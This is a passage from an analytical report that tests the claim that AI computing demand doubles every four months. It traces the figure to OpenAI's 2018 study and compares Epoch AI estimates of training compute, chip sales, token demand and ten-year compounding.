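# Can computing demand keep doubling every four months? Testing the claim against energy supply, fusion and quantum computing

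## Where the four-month figure comes from, and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Building a more capable system has usually meant running more chips for longer, and each new user adds to the computing needed to run the finished system. People who write about AI and energy often say that the computing AI needs doubles every three to four months.

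A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and, after thirty doublings, about a billionfold in ten years. Small differences in the rate matter, since doubling every 3.4 months would make the ten-year factor about 40 billion. If the claim is true, the growth will require vastly more chips, money and electricity, or ways to do vastly more with each of them. Nuclear fusion, as a new source of power, and quantum computers, as a different way of calculating, are often suggested as solutions. If the claim is false, or true only of something narrower than "the computing that AI needs", plans for power stations and grids that rely on it will be wrong by a very large factor.

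### Compute, power and demand

*Compute* means the amount of calculation a computer does or could do. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that training a recent leading language model takes around 10^26 FLOP. If every person on Earth did one operation per second, that would take about 400 million years.

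*Training* produces a model by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Training compute is the total computation used to train one model. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer requests, and each request uses more compute. Language models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Epoch AI explains in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that each weight in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A model that uses N weights per token therefore needs roughly 2N operations for each token, plus an extra amount that grows with the length of the text. Converting a token count into compute requires knowing the size of the model.

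The *doubling time*, T, is the number of months in which a steadily growing quantity doubles. The growth factor per year is 2^(12/T), which is 8 for a doubling time of four months, about 11.5 for 3.4 months and 1.4 for two years. Conversely, tenfold growth in a year means a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Writers on this subject often confuse power with energy. Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. Energy is power multiplied by time. A data centre that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses 1 GW × 8,760 hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours, in a year. Data centres are usually far smaller. According to the International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, a conventional one draws 10 to 25 megawatts. A large one built for AI can draw 100 megawatts or more, and over a year it consumes as much electricity as 100,000 households.

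*Energy efficiency*, in operations per joule, connects computing with electricity:

power (watts) = computing speed (FLOP/s) ÷ energy efficiency (FLOP per joule)

When efficiency improves, compute grows faster than power. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has disclosed that its computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a rise of nine or ten times. Epoch AI estimates that their combined speed rose about 17 times over the same two years, from 103,000 to 1.7 million *H100-equivalents*. (An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that analysts use as a common measure for fleets of mixed chips.) Each watt therefore delivered roughly three quarters more computing at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2023.

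The last distinction is between demand and capacity. *Installed capacity* is the combined speed of all the AI chips that exist. *Demand at a given price* is the computing that users would buy at that price, whether or not anyone can supply it. Demand can exceed capacity for a while, in which case prices rise, customers wait, or they use smaller models. Only running chips draw electricity, so even if demand were accurately measured as doubling every four months, that would not show that electricity use or the stock of chips was growing at that pace.

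### OpenAI's 2018 analysis

The figure comes from OpenAI's blog post *AI and compute* (May 2018). OpenAI's researchers estimated the compute behind a series of well-known AI results and fitted a line through the largest. Since 2012, the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and had grown more than 300,000 times in all. The post compared this with the sevenfold growth expected under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. AI Impacts, a research project, quoted the first version of the post, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months (3.43 for the line of best fit) and 18 months for Moore's law.

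The analysis included only results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough published detail for an estimate. The researchers counted each addition and each multiplication as one operation, regardless of numerical precision. They estimated how many operations the chips actually performed, which is well below the theoretical maximum. Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 10^20 operations.

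They estimated the computing used in training in two ways. Where a paper described the model fully, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes through the data. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the chips' rated speed, assuming that graphics chips (GPUs) achieved about a third of that speed. They could use both methods for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its makers trained it on two GPUs for five to six days, which gives an estimate of 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting the operations gives 0.0054.

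OpenAI aimed to estimate each model's compute to within a factor of two or three. For a trend this steep, that is accurate enough to make the figure a sound description of the runs on the chart. Growth of 300,000 times is about 18 doublings, so a threefold error at one end of the line would move the doubling time only to somewhere between 3.1 and 3.7 months.

However, the chart shows the upper end of compute use in the field. *Attention is all you need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than VGG, an image-recognition network from 2014. OpenAI's researchers listed the paper separately, among results that needed only modest compute, and left it out of the fit. By their figures, AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program also from 2017 and near the top of the chart, used almost 20,000 times as much compute as the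 paper.

The researchers also said they were measuring the compute used to train a single model. They did not use the capacity of the biggest data centre because they wanted to track how powerful the best models were becoming. They noted that most neural network computing in 2018 was inference, which the trend excludes.

This matters because the largest run can grow much faster than total computing by taking a bigger share of it. Faster chips contributed to the trend, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most results came from runs on one to eight GPUs, and in the next two years the large ones came from runs on 10 to 100. By 2018 the biggest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. The cost of a run on five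 million dollars' worth of chips could grow 200,000-fold before it equalled that yearly spending.

OpenAI's researchers used this gap to argue that the trend might last "several more years". They did not extend it to a decade, and they wrote that eventually cost would limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency.

### How a trend in single models became a claim about all of AI

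The qualification that the figure applied to the largest training runs soon dropped away. Stanford University's AI Index for 2019, in a passage that ZME Science quoted, stated that since 2012 "compute has been doubling every 3.4 months", without mentioning the largest runs in that sentence. CSET's *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, still referred to the largest models, but described the growth as being in "their demands for computing power". That phrase fairly describes a training run, but it is easily shortened to "demand for computing power", which most readers would take to mean everybody's demand.

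The most widely circulated version comes from the World Economic Forum. In July 2024, Kemene, Valkhof and Greene-Dewasmes wrote in *AI and energy*, on the Forum's website, that the computational power needed to sustain AI's growth "is doubling roughly every 100 days". Ammanath (2024) had published almost the same sentence there three months earlier in *How to manage AI's energy demand*, and neither article contains a measurement.

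The wording closely matches an older sentence in *Intelligent Computing*, a long survey of the field led from Zhejiang Lab in China and published in November 2022: "the computing power required for AI is doubling every 100 days" (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2022). The survey is probably the origin of the claim, though the resemblance does not prove it. Zhu and colleagues did not measure the rate either. The sentence appears without a reference in an introductory list of challenges, and the journal version published two months later did not add one (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023).

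They also projected growth of more than a million times over five years, which does not follow from their own rate. Doubling every 100 days for five years gives about 18.25 doublings, or a factor of about 310,000. That is close to OpenAI's 300,000, which also built up over roughly five years, and OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months is 103 days. The 100-day figure is most likely OpenAI's result expressed in days. If so, the Forum's 2024 figure describes the largest training runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the last of which took place in 2017.

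Right after the 100-day claim, Ammanath writes that the energy AI tasks require is growing by 26% to 36% a year. That figure should have raised doubts, because computing that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold a year. Both rates can hold for the same computing only if energy efficiency improves more than ninefold every year, and on the estimates above, the efficiency of OpenAI's fleet improved by about three quarters in two years. The two rates almost certainly describe different things. The article is also an early example of the hope that new physics will solve the problem. Ammanath recommends quantum computing as the long-term answer and mentions fusion among the energy sources that AI might help to develop.

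Others then repeated the claim as current fact. Jassem (2024) repeated the 100-day figure in *Chart of the week*, published in the newspaper *The National* that November. In February 2025, the University of Sydney (2025) attributed it on its website to "July 2024 figures" from the Forum, treating an article's publication date as the date of the data.

### Who uses the figure now

No prominent executive or institution seems to have said that demand for computing doubles exactly every four months, though several people have made claims that sound similar. The figure looks like a loose rounding of 3.4 months or 100 days.

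Amin Vahdat, who leads AI infrastructure at Google, told staff in November 2025 that the company's capacity to answer AI requests (inference) must double every six months and grow about 1,000 times within four or five years (Fortune, 2025). Doubling every six months produces a thousandfold increase in five years. Reaching it in four would require doubling every 4.8 months, which is not far from the popular four-month claim. But Vahdat's target covers only inference at one company.

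The consultancy Bain (2025) also writes of AI's "compute demand", and estimates that it is growing at more than twice the rate of Moore's law. Taken at face value, that means demand doubles in a little under a year, or grows just over twofold annually. The same term is used elsewhere for growth of eight or twelve times a year.

The best recent support for a doubling time of about four months comes from Epoch AI, whose analysts estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens at current prices was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. They inferred this from indirect measures, mainly the number of tokens processed by Google and by all providers together. They call the estimates highly uncertain, partly because they do not know how large the models processing those tokens are. If a growing share of tokens comes from small models, such as those that might write search summaries,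 compute grows more slowly than the token count. In the same analysis, they estimated that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing 3.4 times a year. On Epoch AI's current figures, even the training compute of leading models, the quantity OpenAI measured in 2018, now doubles only every 5.2 months.

### The order of the tests

Testing the claim starts with specifying which quantity is doubling: the compute for one model, all inference, the installed stock of chips, or demand at a stated price. Compounding its growth rate over ten years gives the total increase, part of which may come from better chips and software. The rest requires more hardware. Chip factories must be able to make that hardware, and its cost can be compared with company budgets and the world economy.

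Dividing computing speed by energy efficiency gives the power needed in watts. The laws of physics must allow that much power, and people must be able to build what it requires in time, including power stations, transmission lines and data centres. Fusion and quantum computing come later in the report, because we can't judge whether either could fill the shortfall until we know its size and date.

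## Establish what is doubling, and how fast

"Compute demand" can refer to at least five quantities: the compute used to train one leading model, the chips sold in a quarter, the chips installed, the computing a single company buys, and the tokens users request. In recent years, all five have at least doubled each year. Only the number of tokens has doubled in under four months, and the computing needed to process a token varies widely between models.

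### Training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 123 systems dating from 1952 to 2022, compared with the 15 behind OpenAI's 2018 trend. To be included, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. Where a paper did not give the training compute, the researchers estimated it with OpenAI's two methods. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute over time, because steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

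Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. Between 2010 and 2022 it doubled every 5.6 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months. The interval comes from resampling the data a thousand times and, to allow for errors, randomly multiplying each compute estimate by a factor between one half and two. OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months is well below this interval.

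Sevilla and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's small sample and its use of a single trend line. From late 2015, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a few large companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other notable systems of the time. When the researchers separated the two groups, they found that compute doubled about every 10 months for these large models and kept doubling every 5.7 months for the rest. OpenAI's line ran from a small system in 2012 to a very large one in 2017, so it included the jump between the groups. That jump could explain the whole discrepancy. Removing a hundredfold jump from OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth leaves a factor of 3,000, or about 11.6 doublings in five years, which is one every 5.2 months.

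The jump can also make growth look too slow. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov, whose work Sevilla and colleagues discuss, added seven later models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. OpenAI's trend line was too steep because it ended near AlphaGo Zero, an extreme case. Lyzhov's comparison started from that same model, so it understated growth.

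The 10-month figure for large models is also weak. The researchers picked out the 16 systems behind it by eye, then set a numerical threshold to match. They thought the apparent slowdown might be noise. For the seven models that set new records after 2016, the confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months, too wide to rule out OpenAI's figure. The case against a lasting 3.4-month trend therefore depends on the full set of systems and on what happened next.

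Growth continued at roughly the slower pace. Epoch AI, which counts the 2022 paper among its own earlier work, extended the data to May 2024 and recommended a figure of four- to fivefold growth a year, both for notable models and for the largest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier (leading) language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The 90% confidence interval is four- to sixfold a year, or a doubling time of 4.6 to 6 months. The most recent part of the trend is the least certain because data on closed models is limited after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

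### Chips sold and chips installed

Training runs for leading models account for less than half of AI computing, so the number of chips is a better guide to the total. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from revenue data, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and converts them into H100-equivalents. It estimates that computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling about every seven months.

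Epoch AI's analysts fitted this figure to the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter, though people often quote it as the growth of installed capacity. It is an average over a period in which growth slowed sharply. Quarterly sales, measured in computing power, grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 they have grown 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Even in 2023 they doubled every 4.6 months, slower than the popular claim of four. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, enter the figures.

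Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had bought chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, roughly three times as many as a year earlier. The capacity added in 2025 was 2.7 times the capacity added in 2024. When sales growth slows, the stock of chips keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because the existing stock is still small compared with what each new year adds. A tripling to 20 million means that companies added about 13 million in 2025. If they add 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock will grow 2.7-fold, to 53 million. If sales grow 2.5-fold again the year after, the stock will grow 2.6-fold. Unless sales growth speeds up again, the stock's growth will settle at about 2.5-fold a year.

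Some chips that companies have bought are not yet running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installing them took about three months. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if the typical delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two quarters. A constant delay lowers the number of chips in operation but does not change its long-run growth rate.

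### The largest sites and the largest buyers

The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest then was Google's site at Papillion, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. In November 2026, the largest known site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

Announced plans point to a slower pace. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Going from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in about 14 months means the record would double about every 11 months. Another company could still overtake Meta, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so any rival site due to open by then should already be under construction.

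A single company's computing power can grow faster than the industry's if it takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Josh You estimated in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, because a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, while the price of renting chips rose in 2026.

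No company can keep expanding its computing faster than the industry as a whole, because it would eventually need more chips than exist. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20% and quadrupled their computing every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. For them to keep quadrupling their computing, the industry would then have to more than double its investment every year, even with better chips.

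Narrower measures produce much faster rates. Broadcom makes Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the computing power of those it shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, a rate that would mean 16-fold growth in a year. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, has recently been doubling about every month when valued at public prices, or roughly 4,000-fold in a year if that continued. Both figures come from Epoch AI, but neither is strong evidence of how fast the world's computing is growing, because Broadcom's increase came partly from a switch to more powerful chips and OpenAI's researchers are a small group taking up a new tool.

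### Tokens: how many could the world's chips produce?

In Epoch AI's May 2026 study *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla compared the number of tokens users might want with the number existing chips could produce.

To estimate supply, Emberson and Sevilla assumed that all of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, which belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, were running a single model. About 3.4 million of these chips existed at the end of 2025, and they provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The model was Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Emberson and Sevilla also required that every user receive at least 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that feels acceptable.

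Chips process a request in two stages. They first process the whole input at once and store intermediate results for each token in what is called the KV cache. Then they generate the answer one token at a time, reading the weights and the cache from memory for each new token. In both stages, the chips do arithmetic and move data largely at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the stage takes.

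A rack of 72 GB200 chips handles a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output in two stages. Arithmetic is the slower part of the first stage and takes about 1 millisecond per user. In the second stage, moving data takes longer than arithmetic. The rack can read the 500 gigabytes of weights at 576 terabytes a second, so each reading takes about 0.87 milliseconds and the thousand readings needed for the answer take 0.87 seconds. Reading the cache adds about half a millisecond for each user.

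One reading of the weights can serve many users at once, which is why providers group requests into batches. They can also begin the arithmetic for the next batch while the current one is waiting for data. With this overlap, the time for a batch of B users is approximately

time (milliseconds) = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The first expression is the arithmetic and the second is the movement of data. They are equal at about 870 users. Up to that point, adding users reduces the rack time each token takes, because each reading of the weights serves more people. Beyond it, adding users doesn't increase the rack's total output and makes each user wait longer. Longer inputs need much more arithmetic, so the threshold drops to 130 users at 25,000 input tokens.

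Emberson and Sevilla also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. They then compared their predictions with 111 real test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design. The predictions fit best when the chips were assumed to reach 65% of their rated speed in arithmetic and 30% in moving data, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per step. This cut the estimate for one GB200 rack from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000.

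Their final estimate for all the Blackwell chips ranges from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second. The 40-fold range comes from the length of the input, with the same chips and the same model throughout:

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | World output, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

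The short requests represent general use. The longer ones represent AI agents, which often work with large amounts of code or text. A shift from chat to agents can therefore use a lot of capacity without increasing the number of output tokens.

Emberson and Sevilla projected that capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. The total speed of the world's AI chips was growing at that rate, and it would limit capacity in the long run because the speed at which the chips read memory was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year.

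### Tokens: how many do users want?

No one measures the world's demand for tokens directly, so Emberson and Sevilla relied on proxies. Google had recently claimed to process 1.2 billion tokens a second, very likely counting input as well as output. If the ratio of input to output was 8,000 to 1,000, about 130 million of these were output. The newsletter *Exponential View* put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both counts had been growing about tenfold a year, which gives the 3.6-month doubling time.

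They also estimated how many tokens would be needed if software engineers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at leading technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers reportedly had an allowance of $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers worldwide, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers said they used AI daily. If all the daily users matched Meta's average or used the full Apple allowance, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

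On these figures, the world had enough computing for ordinary use. The Blackwell chips alone could have handled all of the world's tokens with a model like Kimi K2.6, if requests were short or medium in length. But for agents with very long inputs, the high estimate for engineers was already eight times what the chips could produce.

If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year. Demand starting at 4 billion tokens a second would overtake a supply starting at 20 billion in about 18 months, and one starting at 6 billion in less than five months. Demand starting at 200 million would take more than four years to overtake the supply starting at 20 billion. The date of a shortage is therefore very uncertain even if both growth rates are right.

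The tenfold rate has its own problems, because the sizes of the models behind the tokens are unknown and prices also changed. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at a quarter to a sixth of GPT-4's price. Some of the growth in tokens is presumably a response to cheaper tokens. More efficient models can also reduce computing demand, when a better small model replaces a large one, or increase it by making new uses worthwhile.

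A doubling time of 3.6 months reasonably describes recent token use, but the computing behind those tokens almost certainly grew more slowly. Google and *Exponential View* count tokens that chips actually processed, and the installed stock of chips only tripled in 2025. If tokens grew tenfold on about three times as many chips, the average token must have needed less computing, unless providers put idle chips to work or moved chips over from other tasks. Emberson and Sevilla suggest that efficiency gains made the rapid growth in tokens possible.

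Supply for running AI agents, the work that worried them most, has also grown faster than they projected. In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Li combined chip sales with an index of how well chips perform at serving models, so the estimate is not directly comparable with the May projection. Still, with demand growing tenfold a year, supply growing 4.6-fold falls behind by a factor of about 2.2 a year, compared with 2.9 at the earlier rate.

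### The growth rates side by side

The table gives the main estimates. Where a source gives only a yearly growth factor or only a doubling time, the other follows from the formula yearly factor = 2^(12/T), where T is the doubling time in months.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 11.5× | 3.4 months | 2012–2018 | OpenAI |
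| Training compute of notable models | 4.4× | 5.6 months | 2010–2022 | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Training compute of unusually large models | 2.3× | 9.9 months | 2015–2022 | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 3.3× | 7 months | since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| The same, during the 2023 surge | about 6× | 4.6 months | 2023 | Epoch AI |
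| The same, more recently | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Installed stock of AI chips | about 3× | 7.6 months | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's computing power | about 4× | 6 months | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's electrical capacity | about 3× | 7.6 months | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 7.6 months | to late 2026 | Epoch AI |
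| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 6 months | 2023 to late 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity to serve tokens from a fixed model | 3.4× | 6.8 months | projected from end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | 5.5 months | one year, to late 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Tokens processed | about 10× | 3.6 months | year to spring 2026 | Epoch AI |

Almost all the recent figures come from Epoch AI, and many of them use the same chip data, so they do not independently confirm one another. An error in Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales would affect several rows at once, but it would have to be very large to matter here. The four-month claim implies eightfold growth a year, while the upper end of the confidence interval for growth in chip sales is 4.1-fold.

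For questions about electricity, the best growth rates to use are those for chips sold and installed, which range from 2.5 to 3.3 times a year.

### What happens when demand outruns supply

A shortage of computing leads to higher prices or rationing, and by spring 2026 there were signs of both. The hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year, and Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Anthropic's annualised sales had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. To get more computing quickly, it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI). The deal gave Anthropic more capacity without increasing the world's total. Anthropic also cut customers' usage limits at busy times and offered incentives to use its models at quieter times.

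Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough computing to meet demand, despite record investment. Computing prices were falling sharply, but usage was rising faster, so total spending went up. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When a more efficient technology makes something cheaper, people may use so much more of it that they consume more resources overall.

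Smaller models reduce some of the demand for computing. Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens in May 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. Kimi was 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so switching to Kimi would mean giving up roughly seven months of progress. The saving in computing is probably smaller than the saving in money, since Epoch AI guesses that about half of what OpenAI charges is profit margin. Emberson and Sevilla expect everyday users to move to cheaper models, while companies keep the largest ones for valuable work such as programming.

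### Google's thousandfold target

According to a CNBC report reproduced in SemiWiki's *All-hands meeting coinciding with GA of Ironwood release*, Amin Vahdat told staff that Google must increase its serving capacity 1,000-fold in four to five years "for essentially the same cost and increasingly, the same power". He said Google would invest, but was not trying to outspend its competitors. TechRadar's *Google tells employees they need to double their work every 6 months* describes the goal as keeping cost and power consumption the same, but Vahdat's wording leaves room for some growth in both.

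Taken literally, a thousandfold increase at constant power over five years would require Google to quadruple what it does with each joule every year. Chips alone are unlikely to provide that. OpenAI's computing power per watt has improved by about a third a year, a rate that would multiply it by a little over four in five years. If Google's chips improved at the same rate, more efficient software and smaller models would have to provide a further factor of more than 200.

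This is possible only because serving capacity measures how many requests Google can answer, not how many operations its chips perform. If engineers halve the computing needed for an answer, serving capacity doubles without new chips. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company was expanding capacity through more efficient hardware, software and models, as well as new investment. Shay Boloor, an analyst at Futurum Equities, thought Google could probably double its serving capacity every six months. He named power, cooling, networking and data-centre construction times as the main obstacles.

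The target is evidence that Google expects demand for its AI services to grow very quickly. It would be wrong to multiply Google's present electricity use by 1,000 on that basis, because Vahdat asked for the extra computing capacity without a matching rise in electricity use.

### Time horizons are not compute

The growth in tokens is easy to confuse with another widely quoted AI trend, the growth in models' time horizons, because both happen to have a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling at that rate.

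A time horizon is measured in hours of human work and depends on the tasks in the test. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour task is one that would take two hours for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. A model with a two-hour time horizon can't necessarily do everything such a person could do in two hours, and a time horizon doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of computing.

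Time horizons now seem to be growing much faster than in METR's original data, where they doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) cautions that the rate is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, so comparisons between versions of the test are rough. Meanwhile, growth in the computing power of new chips has slowed from sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models have improved by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, which is linear growth with no fixed doubling time.

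## Compound the rate over ten years and split it into its causes

A quantity that doubles every T months grows in n months by a factor of

growth = 2^(n/T)

Applied to a range of doubling times, from OpenAI's 3.4 months to the 24 months of Moore's law, the formula gives:

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1,540× | 205,000× | 42 billion× |
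| 4 months | 8× | 512× | 32,768× | 1.07 billion× |
| 6 months | 4× | 64× | 1,024× | 1.05 million× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 35× | 380× | 145,000× |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 16× | 102× | 10,000× |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 2.8× | 5.7× | 32× |

Because the doubling time is in the exponent, even a 10% error in it greatly changes the ten-year total. A doubling time of 4.4 months instead of 4 lowers total growth to 160 million-fold, and one of 3.6 months raises it to 11 billion-fold. Real estimates are less precise than that. Epoch AI's confidence interval for growth in the computing power of chips sold is 2.7- to 4.1-fold a year, or 21,000- to 1.3 million-fold over a decade. Using its doubling time since 2024 (nine months) instead of its average since 2022 (seven months) lowers the ten-year total 14-fold.

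A shorter fitting period increases the error in a ten-year projection. Suppose someone calculates a growth rate from the first and last measurements in a series, and the first is a third of its true value. If the series covers five years, the ten-year projection is nine times too high. If it covers two years, the projection is 243 times too high, and if it covers one year, almost 60,000 times too high. The tenfold yearly growth in tokens, the best recent support for the four-month claim, is based on about one year of counts.

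### Exponential and S-shaped growth

Compounding also assumes that the rate holds for the whole decade. Growth that runs into a limit, such as a saturated market, often follows an S-shaped curve instead. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the limit the quantity has already reached:

growth rate now = initial growth rate × (1 − current size ÷ limit)

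When a quantity on this path reaches 10% of its limit, its doubling time has lengthened only from 4 months to 4.4, a change nobody could detect in data where each estimate may be wrong by a factor of two. Yet it then needs only about 13 months to reach 50% of the limit, and another 13 to reach 90%. A good exponential fit is therefore almost no evidence about how close the limit is.

Spending on computers rose as a share of GDP for about forty years and then fell. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less*, computers took a negligible share of GDP in 1959 and about 1% in 2000. The share fell after the dot-com crash, and computing hardware now accounts for about 0.6% of GDP, even though computing kept getting cheaper.

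### More chips, faster chips and busier chips

The amount of computing that a group of chips performs in a given period depends on three factors:

computing = number of chips × speed per chip × share of time in use

A running chip also spends time waiting for data, so analysts usually express the last factor as a share of the chip's rated speed. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assumed 40% for large training runs. Raising that to 100% would multiply computing by 2.5, a one-time gain equal to just over five months of growth at eightfold a year.

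Nearly all of a decade's growth must therefore come from more chips and faster ones. To measure both, Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They defined an AI supercomputer as a single site with enough AI chips to train large models. When owners had not published a machine's power or cost, the researchers estimated it from the number and type of chips. They fitted trends to the 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they started operating.

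The speed of these leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. More chips and faster chips each contributed 1.6-fold a year. Energy efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips, since cooling and other overheads already used little of the power. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year and power needs 2.0-fold. Dividing the growth in speed by the gain in efficiency gives 1.9-fold growth in power, which matches the 2.0-fold figure within the margin of error.

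The trend depends on where it starts. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of AI supercomputer capacity, and several large scientific machines from 2017 and 2018 lie well above the fitted line. In January 2019 the fastest machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 chips. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and about 57 times Summit's speed. Growth between these two machines was 1.93-fold a year, which compounds to about 700-fold over a decade, while 2.5-fold a year compounds to about 9,500-fold.

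Both rates are far below eightfold a year. The next table shows what eightfold growth would require if chips kept improving at the pace Pilz and colleagues measured. Growth in speed per dollar is the growth in speed they measured divided by the growth in cost.

| Quantity | Growth per year, 2019–2025 | Needed per year for eightfold growth | Needed over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total speed | 2.5× | 8× | 1.07 billion× |
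| Speed per chip | 1.6× | 1.6× (unchanged) | 110× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 5× | 10 million× |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× | 1.34× (unchanged) | 19× |
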